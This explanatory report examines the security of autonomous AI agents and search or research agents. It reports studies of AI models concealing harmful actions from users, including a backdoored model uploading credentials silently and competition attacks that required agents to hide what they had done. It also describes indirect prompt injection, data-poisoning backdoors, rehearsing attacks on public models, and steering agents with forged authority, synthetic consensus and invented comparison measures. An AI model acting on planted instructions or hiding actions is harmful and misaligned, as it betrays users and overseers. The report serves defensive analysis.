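# Can the security of autonomous AI agents be assured while the same models are used for search and research?

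## Autonomous agents and what it means to assure their security

An autonomous agent is a language model connected to tools that chooses and carries out a series of actions without a person approving each one. The tools might be a web browser, an email account, a command line or a payment service. Many of these agents run on the same models that answer search questions and write research reports for the public. All of these models are vulnerable because text they read during a task can change what they do next, and almost anyone can publish text on the open web.

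Security assurance is justified confidence that a system meets a stated security claim against a stated attacker, based on evidence that outsiders can check. Engineers have long assured the security of bank cards and door locks, but they have only recently begun trying to do the same for autonomous agents, and it is not obvious how much assurance is possible.

### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot install a program or send a message on its own. It needs a harness to do these things, which is the ordinary software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and permissions.

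The harness starts by assembling the model's context, which is everything the model receives as input. The context holds standing instructions from the operator (the company that runs the agent), the user's request, a description of each tool, and perhaps notes from earlier sessions. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs. The harness runs the call, adds the result to the context and passes the full context back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on time, money or steps.

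Suppose an employee asks an office assistant to research accounting add-ons, choose one and install it. The model probably starts with a web search, and the harness returns a page of results. The model then opens a comparison article, and the harness adds the article's full text to the context that contains the employee's request. After reading a few more articles, the model calls the email tool to find out which accounting program the company uses, then calls the installer. Harnesses usually label each piece of text by source, but the model reads the labels as more text and can disregard them.

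*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents fail, defines an agent by much the same loop: it receives a high-level goal, breaks it into sub-tasks, acts through tools, observes the results and updates its plan, then repeats. The definition adds the condition that people check the system far less often than it acts. For security, this condition is the most important part of the definition. If a person checks every forty steps and a web page manipulates the agent at step three, the agent can act on the manipulation for thirty-seven steps before anyone looks.

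### From answering to acting

A search agent is a system in which a model issues web queries, reads the results and writes an answer. Someone might ask one which accounting add-on suits a small firm. With a plain list of links, they would have looked at the pages themselves, and a clumsy layout or an odd domain name might have warned them. They can still open the links in the agent's answer, and nothing happens until they act on it.

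A deep research agent plans many rounds of retrieval and writes a long report with citations. Checking every source becomes impractical, since a reader might open three links but not eighty. The report also shows little of the choices behind it, such as which queries the model never ran and which pages it discarded. But a person, not the agent, reads the conclusion and acts on it.

Once the agent acts on its own findings, that reading disappears too. Tom's Guide, in *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots*, describes the usual way of using a chatbot: type a prompt, wait, then take the answer somewhere else yourself. This last step is an unintended safeguard, because it gives a person the chance to catch a false conclusion before it has consequences. Syed and colleagues similarly argue that people can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, while an agent can turn the same error into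 an action that is hard to reverse, and can repeat it before anyone notices.

Their survey also sorts deployments by how bad a failure would be. Information retrieval is low risk, research assistance is moderate, and managing financial accounts or deploying code is high, with a critical tier above that for irreversible harm. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they fit the add-on task well. In a single run, the task begins as retrieval, turns into research and ends with new software connected to the company's books. Syed and colleagues warn against carrying safeguards suited to the low tier into the higher ones, but a single agent can do this in a few minutes without anyone having decided on it.

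### One task in three versions

The add-on task will serve as the running example from here on, in three versions that differ in where a person stands.

- Version A: the assistant reports what it found. A person reads the answer, decides on an add-on and installs it.
- Version B: the assistant chooses an add-on and prepares the installation. A person approves or refuses it.
- Version C: the assistant chooses and installs the add-on alone.

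In all three versions, the assistant can access company files and email. In version A, a person decides about the add-on but does not necessarily see what the assistant did with the mailbox during the research. The assistant's access is easy to overlook here because the human decision makes this version look harmless.

Version B has a subtler problem, because the person approves a request that the assistant wrote and relies on pages that only the assistant read. Syed and colleagues list approval fatigue and automation bias (the habit of trusting a machine's output) as typical problems with this arrangement.

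Products on sale already combine versions A, B and C. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that run on their own cloud computer and keep working after the user leaves. According to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, a Dot can work with more than 4,000 apps. Its unprompted background research is close to version A, with the mailbox problem partly solved, because it uses read-only tools that cannot send messages, change content in an app or control the browser. One of OpenAI's examples fits version B: a Dot noticed that a tester had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it after the tester approved it. Dots also have built-in rules for when to act independently and when to ask, and users can add their own. Any action these rules allow without asking the user falls under version C.

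### How many people use them

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026), citing Alphabet's October results, reports that Google's nearest equivalent, the Gemini app, had more than a billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. These figures are not comparable because one is weekly and the other monthly, and neither measures searches, since people also use these apps to draft letters and write code. OpenAI stated earlier, when it had about 900 million weekly users, that search within ChatGPT had nearly tripled in a year.

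Google's search engine is becoming less distinct from its AI search. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), told investors that people were adopting a single search experience across AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with Google's results, and AI Mode, its conversational search. By October, Google was merging both with traditional search, according to Free Press Journal's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*, and AI Mode queries were about three times as long as traditional ones. Someone who types a question into Google may therefore be using a search agent without having chosen one.

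Far fewer people use agents so far. The Chinese technology outlet 三易生活, in *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026), reported OpenAI's figure of more than 35 million weekly users for its coding agent, Codex, and the companion app ChatGPT Work. That is about 3 percent of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. The figure is a rough measure of autonomous use, since it presumably includes people who watch every step and leaves out agents that other firms build on OpenAI's models. Use seems to be growing fast. In the earlier statement, OpenAI reported just over 2 million weekly users for Codex alone, though the two figures cover different products.

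Individual products are also starting to combine searching and acting. Rijo reports that Google plans to bring agents into Search next, for tasks such as bookings and purchases. Paying customers can already use Google's Gemini 4 Argon model in both the Gemini app and AI Mode, and the Free Press Journal reports that teams in Chrome, Ads and Search have used it to write code.

However, a large part of the public may not be using the same model that runs a company's agent, because free Gemini accounts have had only Flash-Lite since 9 October. Testing is needed to establish how much an attacker can learn about one model from a weakness in another of the same family.

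### Kinds of attack

Most attacks on these systems arrive as untrusted content, meaning any text or image the model receives that someone other than the user or the operator could have written or altered. In the add-on task, untrusted content includes every web page the assistant opens and much of the company's incoming email.

In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in a model's input so that the model serves the attacker. The injection is indirect when the instructions are in content the agent retrieves. A review of accounting software might contain a line of white text on a white background telling AI assistants to install a particular add-on and email the company's ledger to a given address. The employee never sees the line, but it reaches the model with the rest of the page. Syed and colleagues trace the problem to a basic limitation of current models, which do not reliably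 separate trusted instructions from untrusted text in their context.

Indirect prompt injection differs from a jailbreak, though people often confuse the two. A jailbreak gets a model past the limits its developer trained into it. For example, a user might wrap a request for malware in a story about a fictional programmer. That user is the attacker, whereas in indirect prompt injection the user is the victim. An injection also doesn't need the model to do anything it would normally refuse, since installing add-ons and sending emails are part of the office assistant's job.

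Data poisoning happens earlier, while a developer is building the model. The attacker alters the training data so that the finished model has a flaw or a preference. For example, a vendor publishes thousands of web articles praising its add-on, a developer collects them as training text, and the model later recommends the add-on from memory.

Evidence manipulation means publishing false or slanted content that changes a model's conclusion without giving it any instruction. One example is a fake comparison site that ranks one add-on first and cites an invented security audit. The site contains no command for a filter to catch, and a human researcher might believe it too. The vendor's articles could be used for poisoning if the model is trained on them, or for evidence manipulation if it retrieves them during a task.

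Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attacker reaches the goal. Syed and colleagues cite a benchmark by Zhan and colleagues with 1,054 test cases of indirect injection, in which attacks on an agent built on GPT-4, a model from 2023, succeeded in roughly one case in four. Counting attempts instead of cases can change the rate a great deal. If an attacker makes ten attempts on each of a hundred cases, and forty attempts succeed across thirty of the cases, the rate is 4 percent per attempt and 30 percent per case.

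### What a security claim has to name

The claim that an agent is secure can be checked only if it specifies a system, an attacker, a harm and a level of confidence. For version C of the office assistant, the claim might cover this model in this harness with these permissions, facing an attacker who can publish any web page but cannot send email to the company or access its network. The harm would be company files leaving the company. The claim would then be that this harm occurs in at most one in 100,000 tasks where the assistant encounters such an attack, and that the evidence supports this bound with 95 percent confidence.

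If any of the four changes, the old evidence may no longer apply. A new version of the model is a new system. An attacker who can also write to the employee's inbox has a second way to attack. An assistant that never leaks a file may still install a malicious add-on, which is a different harm.

Even a limit of one successful attack in 100,000 would allow 350 successes in a week if 35 million people each gave an agent one task and every task met an attack. Real attacks would presumably be far rarer, but nobody can determine their frequency in advance because attackers choose it.

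This is also where security parts company with reliability. Write S for the system, H for the harm and K for the set of attacks open to the stated attacker. The security claim is then

P(H | S, k) ≤ ε for every attack k in K,

where ε is the tolerated rate, here one in 100,000. Reliability is an average over the tasks that people ordinarily bring. Suppose the assistant picks a sound add-on in 999 tasks out of 1,000 and goes wrong in the last because of an odd phrase on one web page. Its reliability is 99.9 percent. An attacker who learns the phrase can put it on every page about accounting software, and the assistant may then fail nearly every time it reads one. The reverse can happen too: an assistant with poor taste in software, and with no means of sending anything out of the company, is unreliable and yet secure against leaks.

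A good test score is also not enough to assure an agent's security. Many of the best-known agent benchmarks measure capability, such as whether an agent can fix real software faults (SWE-bench) or navigate websites (WebArena). Syed and colleagues point out that these scores do not by themselves measure resistance to attack, and they call this imbalance in what researchers evaluate the "capability-trust gap".

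Benchmarks made of attacks are better evidence of security, but a low success rate on a fixed list shows only that those attacks mostly fail. An attacker can write a new one or keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have about a 63 percent chance of at least one success. A score therefore has to be part of a longer argument, which engineers call an assurance case, that also gives reasons to expect untested attacks to fail.

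## How agents inherit the weaknesses of a widely used model

The company behind an office assistant usually writes the harness and sets the permissions, but it rents the model from a developer that offers the same model, or a closely related one, to the public. The assistant therefore inherits flaws that the company did not introduce and may be unable to remove. Attackers can also study those flaws in the public model without interacting with the assistant.

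### What the model brings with it

Before a model can read a conversation, software turns it into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) traces the weakness to this step. A chat template joins the operator's instructions, the user's request and the tool results end to end, and the labels that mark their sources are just more tokens in the sequence. The model processes all the tokens in the same way, so only training inclines it to treat a line on a review page differently from the employee's request. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls the failure to distinguish them "instruction boundary collapse".

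Training also teaches models to follow instructions and to give some sources more weight than others. An attacker can exploit this by writing text that appears to come from an administrator. When Hofer and colleagues had one model write and refine injections against another, many of the successful texts imitated system overrides. Generic overrides often worked on the first attempt against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but mostly failed against GPT-5, which continued with the user's task.

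*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found similar differences on cloned shopping, email and networking sites. Appeals to authority worked most often on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5 was most vulnerable to social proof (claims that others have already complied) and to appeals to consistency. So deference to authority varies between models, but agents built on the same model start with the same susceptibilities.

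### How few documents can plant a backdoor

Data poisoning can give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that ordinary tests do not reveal because it appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each containing some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A hundred documents did not work, but 250 made models of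 every size produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

However, the first backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, which is less harmful than theft, and the experiment ended before post-training, the later stages in which a developer turns a raw text predictor into an assistant or agent. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a second backdoor, which switched the model's language.

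In an October 2026 follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harmful action. They poisoned 0.1 percent of a training corpus, then turned the models trained on it into command-line agents using only clean data. The poison looked like ordinary technical writing and stated as fact that a trigger calls for a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's address. The largest agent, at 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 percent of prompts when the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic". The figure was 10.5 percent when the trigger was a rare string of characters planted in the material the agent read. The file path is the more worrying trigger because the victim's own request supplies it. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well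 as unpoisoned models on tests of ordinary ability.

That was a large amount, though, because 0.1 percent of the corpus is about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4 percent of prompts. No one has yet matched the 250-document result for a harmful action.

An attacker must also get the documents into a training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would end up in one. It detected comments on 3.4 percent of sampled pages, 71.9 percent of its test comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those survived filtering. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of 0.13 percent per page. An attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 comments, which automated posting could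 manage, but about 385 million to place 500,000. Even the estimate of 190,000 may be too low, since these comments averaged under 40 words, while Souly's poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens.

The evidence on whether poison survives post-training is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that preference training, which rewards the answers people prefer, barely changed their backdoor, and that larger models were more vulnerable. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues poisoned training data to favour one brand over another, and found that instruction tuning removed more of the effect in larger models than in smaller ones. Nobody has shown publicly that an outsider can plant a harmful action in a model of commercial size. If an outsider did plant one, every agent built on that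 model could carry the same trigger.

### Rehearsal on a public service

An attacker can use prompt injection without access to the model's training. To get the office assistant to install a malicious add-on, they can paste a draft review page into a public chat service that runs the same model and ask for a recommendation. If the draft fails, they revise it. With a paid programming interface, they can also build an imitation of the assistant with a mailbox and an installer. They then publish only the drafts that work. The model's developer might notice the testing, but the assistant's owner cannot see it.

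Hofer and colleagues automated this process. One model wrote injections, a second scored the target's responses, and the program kept and revised the best candidates. Their most general version tuned an injection on sample tasks, without knowing what the user would ask. A tuning run took about 2.4 hours. Against GPT-5, the injections succeeded in 4.7 percent of test runs, but for 30 percent of the task pairs, at least one of four independent attempts succeeded.

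The attacks had to be tuned on tasks similar to the real one. Their success rate against GPT-5 fell to zero on travel bookings, a domain the researchers had left out of the tuning.

### Two public competitions

The largest tests of this kind were two public competitions that offered people prizes for making simulated agents misbehave. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran them with the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the first, held in March and April 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the second.

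| | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | about 3.4% | about 3.2% |

The 2025 participants tried to make agents leak private data, produce prohibited content or take forbidden actions. They could attack directly in the chat or indirectly through content the agent read. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1 percent of the time, compared with 5.7 percent for direct ones. These rates are higher than the one in the table because the organisers counted sessions rather than attempts. The organisers then tried 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. A single query succeeded in 20 to 60 percent of the scenarios, depending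 on the model, and ten queries succeeded in nearly all of them for most models.

The 2026 competition allowed only indirect attacks and added a concealment requirement. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and then gave the user a final answer with no sign of it. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

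The rules also let participants try an attack, watch the agent's response and submit the attack for judging only if it looked promising. They made about four attempts for every submission. One submission in eight succeeded, compared with one attempt in 31.

Participants saw the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They also switched off extended reasoning in most of the models, all of which date from 2025 or earlier.

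### Whether attacks carry over

Rehearsing attacks on one model is more useful if they also work on others. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model in the competition. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked between 44 and 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus. The sample of 44 is small, and participants reused ideas across models, which may have inflated the transfer rates.

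Korgul and colleagues tested six models on the same 630 prompt injections. Those that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other five models 82.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 39.1 percent for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1. The overlap with GPT-5 is far greater than chance would produce. For example, 20 percent of all the injections worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but 90 percent of those that worked on GPT-5 did.

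Attackers therefore benefit most from testing their attacks on the most resistant model available. A smaller, free model from the same family is less useful. Among Claude models, attacks that succeeded against the small Haiku 4.5 worked on Opus no more than 10 percent of the time. Restricting free users to a small model may therefore slow attackers slightly, but only until they pay for a subscription.

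Machine-generated attacks have worked less consistently. Hofer and colleagues also used the internal calculations of Qwen3-4B to produce strings of near-random tokens, which worked in 22 to 36 percent of tests on much larger Qwen models but in under 2 percent on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. More recent results narrow this gap. In *SEAL* (2026), a study of attacks through poisoned tools, triggers tuned on open models remained effective against GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5, especially when they relied on structural patterns.

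There is less evidence on transfer between whole products because most experiments change only the model. The closest evidence comes from an attack template in the 2026 competition that presented the task as a simulation with a control panel. One participant's variants of it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The scenarios had different tools and tasks, but they were simulations rather than products on sale.

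### The arithmetic of shared failure

Suppose 1,000 agents read the same malicious page and each has a 1 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, about 10 agents will be compromised, with a standard deviation of about 3, and losing 30 or more would be extremely unlikely. If the agents can only fail all together, the average is still 10, but there is a 99 percent chance that none are compromised and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 are.

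Real agents fall somewhere between. For n agents that each fail with probability p, where ρ is the correlation between any two failures, the number compromised has

variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The standard deviation is about 3 when the correlation between agents, ρ, is 0, and about 100 when ρ is 1. A correlation of just 0.1 raises it to about 32, so a modest overlap between agents makes large losses much more likely.

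Rehearsal also raises the average loss. When all the agents fail together, a 1 percent failure rate means that one draft page in a hundred beats the model. An attacker needs to test about 100 drafts on average to find one that works, and 300 drafts give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The attacker then publishes only that draft, which raises the expected loss from 10 agents to 1,000. If failures were fully independent, rehearsal would gain the attacker nothing, because a draft that succeeded in testing would have done so by luck and would be no more likely to work on the next agent.

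In practice, a page that works once may not work again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again. At that rate, a rehearsed page would compromise about 500 of the 1,000 agents if they all read it in conditions close to those of the rehearsal.

### What wide use does for defenders

Heavy use also helps defenders. A flaw in a popular model is likely to surface sooner because more people are looking for it, and the developer of a hosted model can update the model for every customer at once. Gray Swan gave developers the successful attacks on their own models. Some newer models are harder to attack. On the rerun attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 45 percent of the time, and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, failed 16 percent of the time. That comparison doesn't show what caused the improvement, and 16 percent is still high for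 an agent with access to a company's files.

Attackers in the competition also showed little sign of running out of ideas. For every model, successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts throughout. Nobody repaired the models during the competition, so this shows only that there were many working attacks. But a developer has to find and fix most of them, while an attacker can keep one private until it is needed. Repairs also don't reach people running a downloaded copy of the model.

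Differences between harnesses weaken the case for shared failure more. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 16.2 percent of attempts when it operated a computer screen and 8.9 percent when it called tools directly. Korgul and colleagues found that malicious buttons worked more than three times as often as malicious links, and that fitting the text to the user's task could raise the success rate nearly sixfold. A malicious page tested in a chat window may therefore fail against the office assistant. Even when a page succeeds, the harness limits what the assistant can do.

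This variety disappears when many people use the same product. Anyone who subscribes to a mass-market agent such as OpenAI's Dots can practice attacks on much the same harness that its other customers use.

### Would a separate model help?

One response is to give agents a private model that outsiders cannot query. Hofer and colleagues offer some support for this, concluding that access to the target is still a meaningful barrier for attackers. But the transfer results suggest that a private model will be vulnerable to attacks developed on other models if it is less resistant than the best public ones.

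Few companies can train a leading model, so most that want a private one would probably adapt an open model. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, small enough for a company to run itself. Prompt injections hijacked them in 82 to 100 percent of simulated banking tests.

A downloaded model may also come with a backdoor. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) acted as a dishonest publisher and fine-tuned two open models to upload the user's credentials whenever the system date was in 2026. The models did so on at least 99.6 percent of triggered requests, and their replies never mentioned the upload. Standard benchmarks did not distinguish them from clean versions. A monitor that checked each tool call before it ran caught every upload and wrongly flagged 1.73 percent of legitimate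 calls, but the researchers tried only one kind of malicious command.

A developer who trains a model from scratch avoids the risk of a dishonest model publisher, but may still train on poisoned web pages. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, supplies 97 percent of the documents available for Dolma 3, a large open training set, and all of the documents in two other training sets that Graf and colleagues examined. Developers who work separately can therefore train on the same poisoned pages.

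A security claim also cannot depend on attackers being unable to reach the model. If an office assistant answers messages from outside the organization, strangers can query it by email. Security engineers normally assume that the attacker knows how the system works, and Hofer and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker knows an agent's prompts and tools.

A large organisation could instead split its agents evenly between two unrelated models. If the models shared no weaknesses, one malicious page could compromise at most 500 of the 1,000 agents. But the 90 percent overlap between GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests that splitting the agents would help much less against a well-rehearsed attack. For most companies, a heavily tested public model in a restrictive harness is probably safer.

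## How web pages steer search and research agents without giving orders

A restrictive harness limits what an agent can do, but the agent still has to read the web to do its job, which leaves it open to evidence manipulation. For example, the vendor of a poor accounting add-on can use misleading web pages to convince the office assistant that the add-on is the best one, without ordering the assistant to install it. The harness then allows the installation because the employee asked for an accounting add-on.

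### What a publisher can influence at each stage

*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides a research run into retrieval, planning, evidence integration and report writing. Publishers have some influence over all four.

During retrieval, the agent sends queries to a search engine and chooses which results to open. A publisher can write a page that ranks well for likely queries, or add a comment to a page that already does. The publisher can also shape the snippet, the short summary under a search result, which some agents read without opening the page. A site can recognise an agent's requests and send it a different page from the one people see. None of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed had tested this technique, called cloaking, on research agents.

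Planning depends on what the agent has already read. If a review warns that some accounting add-ons corrupt tax codes, the agent may search for that problem next. A vendor who planted the warning can have a page ready for that search, even if the page would never have ranked for the employee's original request. Only nine of the 34 studies dealt with planning.

An agent weighing evidence has to decide which claims to accept. Most systems leave this decision to the model, which relies on signs that are easy to fake, such as an institutional name, a recent date or agreement between several sources.

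Each accepted claim appears in the report with a citation to its source, and a false claim from a planted page gets the same kind of citation as a true one. Luo and colleagues call this citation laundering. A reader is less likely to notice one bad source in a report with dozens of good ones.

### Generative engine optimisation

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the practice of writing pages so that AI answers include them. Its counterpart, search engine optimisation, aims for a high position in a list of links. Aggarwal and colleagues were the first to study GEO formally, in 2024, and according to Luo and colleagues, they found that it could raise a page's visibility in generated answers by up to 40 percent. The techniques include adding statistics, quotations and citations, and writing in an authoritative tone.

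Much of this steering is harmless. A software firm that publishes its prices in a clear table helps both the agent and the customer. Steering becomes manipulation when the firm invents statistics or poses as an independent reviewer. The boundary is not sharp, and an agent that sees only the text may be unable to tell real statistics from invented ones.

Competition also pushes vendors towards manipulation. Nestaas and colleagues, cited by Luo and colleagues, describe a prisoner's dilemma in which each vendor gains by manipulating AI answers whatever the others do, but everyone is worse off when they all do it.

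### Editing a page that agents already read

Getting a new page to rank well is difficult. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies an easier approach, WARP (Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning), in which the attacker finds a public page that agents often retrieve and adds a sentence to it.

Researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and cancelling a cable subscription, through three open research systems. Between 17 and 23 percent of the pages the systems retrieved were on sites where the public can post, mainly Reddit. The same pages also came up repeatedly for different questions. One system retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions about a product comparison. An attacker can therefore reach many users without knowing how any of them will word a question.

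To test the attack without altering the live web, Zhang and colleagues intercepted the search results. They took the most frequently retrieved public page for each topic and added about 13 words to its snippet, recommending an invented product or service. The attack succeeds only if the system retrieves the page and then uses the added text:

P(mention) = P(retrieval) × P(mention | retrieval).

The three systems retrieved the altered page in 57 to 76 percent of runs, and 22 to 37 percent of all reports named the invented product. One of them, Co-STORM, retrieved the page in 60.6 percent of runs and named the product in 50.6 percent of those, or about 31 percent of all its reports. The paper's abstract gives 38 to 51 percent as a citation rate, but in the results this is the share of reports that named the product when the system had retrieved the page.

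Success also depended on the topic. When a system retrieved the altered page, it named an invented roadside assistance service in 45 to 100 percent of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30 percent. An attacker could not target questions about weight-loss supplements because the systems rarely retrieved the same public page twice.

All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so current models may be harder to fool. Zhang and colleagues did not attack commercial products because they would have had to publish the false text. They did find that 12.1 percent of Gemini Deep Research's citations pointed to sites where the public can post, compared with 0.4 percent for OpenAI Deep Research, so an attack through Reddit would probably reach far more of Gemini's reports than OpenAI's.

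Blocking such sites stops this attack but doesn't protect against false pages on other sites. It lowered the average quality score of Co-STORM's reports only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, though Zhang and colleagues doubt that the score reflects the loss of first-hand experience. Filters that look for unnatural text performed poorly because the planted sentences read more smoothly than real comments.

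### How often models endorse false evidence

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests what models do with false evidence after they find it. Its framework, SearchGEO, assumes the attacker's page is already in the search results, and the first search in every attacked task returns it. The success rates therefore correspond to the second factor in the WARP formula, and rates on the open web would be lower.

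Thirteen models each answered 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each model answered every question once without an attack and six times with one, for a total of 308 cases per model. There were five kinds of attack, one of which had two variants. An attack counted as successful if the final answer recommended the attacker's product or service.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Average success | Highest for any model |
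|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text, as an instruction | Hides a command to the AI in the page's code | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden text, as a fact | Hides a false factual claim in the same places | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Misleading snippet | Puts the claim in the search summary but not on the page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| Forged authority | Creates one page that looks institutional | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Synthetic consensus | Creates three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
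| Citation chain | Creates an authority, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 75.0% |

Hidden instructions almost never worked in these tests, but faked authority and agreement often did. Overall attack success rates ranged from 0.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.4-mini at 0.8 percent. Smaller models were often more vulnerable than larger ones from the same developer. Attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, succeeded 12.5 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues warn that people on cheaper plans may get less protection without knowing it.

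Synthetic consensus was much more effective with more separate sources. On Gemini 3 Flash, it succeeded 39 percent of the time with one false source, 55 percent with two and 77 percent with three. Repeating a single source or moving the false pages up or down the results had little effect. Chen and colleagues tested only one model here. The result fits the usual advice to check a claim against several sources, but an attacker who can publish one page can usually publish three.

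Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, found a similar problem in ten agents. They kept the invented brand and the false claim constant, but presented the claim as a bare assertion, inside a natural-looking guide, or with supporting ratings, certificates and user feedback. Agents became worse at recognising the false evidence as it appeared better supported. A prompt urging caution made them verify more, but agents that had already accepted a false claim rarely dropped it after checking.

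A defensive prompt helped somewhat in SearchGEO too, reducing the attack success rate from 31.4 to 24.6 percent on Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4 to 6.1 percent on MiniMax-M2.7. But when Chen and colleagues switched Gemini 3 Flash to the default harness of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, attacks with forged authority succeeded 31.8 percentage points more often.

Among the citation-chain attacks that did not win a recommendation, 15 percent still moved the answer noticeably towards the attacker's claim. GPT-5.4-mini made these judgements, though it had also written the false pages and was one of the models under test. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with its judgements on a sample.

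### Inventing a standard of comparison

Praising a product on a web page is less effective at steering agents when honest pages contradict the praise. Luo and colleagues tested this in a sandbox, where they invented five products in each of 20 categories and fixed their scores on four ordinary criteria. One product led on three criteria, and the attacker's product came third overall. A model then wrote 18 honest web pages per category. In a second version, only six pages covered the category under test, as might happen with a little-discussed topic.

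Research agents built on Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3 searched in three rounds, wrote a report and named a top pick. Without an attack, they always chose the best product. The attacker could add three pages. When the attacker used these pages to call its own product the best overall, the agents ranked that product first in none of the runs with 18 honest pages and 6 percent of the runs with six. Adding a sentence that instructed AI assistants to choose the product changed these rates to 5 and 1 percent, respectively.

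Agenda seeding was much more effective. The attacker invents a measure for comparing products, then publishes evidence that the target product does well on it. The following example is from a Kimi-K3 run about portable power stations.

The agent's first queries were general and returned a buying guide that agreed with the honest reviews but added a passage about a fictitious "Transient Load Stability Index". According to the guide, reviewers often overlook this index, although it predicts long-term satisfaction better than a specification sheet. The guide never mentioned the attacker's product, the Ampere Flow, so it did not look like an advertisement. The same round of queries returned a technical explainer about the index, also written by the attacker.

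In the second round, the agent searched for the index by name and found the attacker's third page, a laboratory report in which the Ampere Flow came out far ahead. The agent's final report ranked the Ampere Flow first, although it led on none of the four ordinary criteria and its rival, the Wattix Grid, led on three.

Across the three models, agenda seeding put the attacker's product first in 16 percent of reports when there were 18 honest pages and in 28 percent when there were six. At least 96 percent of reports mentioned the invented measure. Several honest pages contradicted the claim that the Ampere Flow was the best power station, but none contradicted its score on the invented measure, because nobody else had written about that measure.

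This may also explain why false consensus had little effect here but a large one in SearchGEO. The honest pages in the sandbox compared the attacker's product directly with better ones. In real search results, the only information about an obscure product may be what its vendor has planted.

The models differed in how much weight they gave the invented measure. DeepSeek mentioned it in every report but ranked the attacker's product first in only 5 percent of them, compared with 35 percent for Qwen and 30 percent for Kimi.

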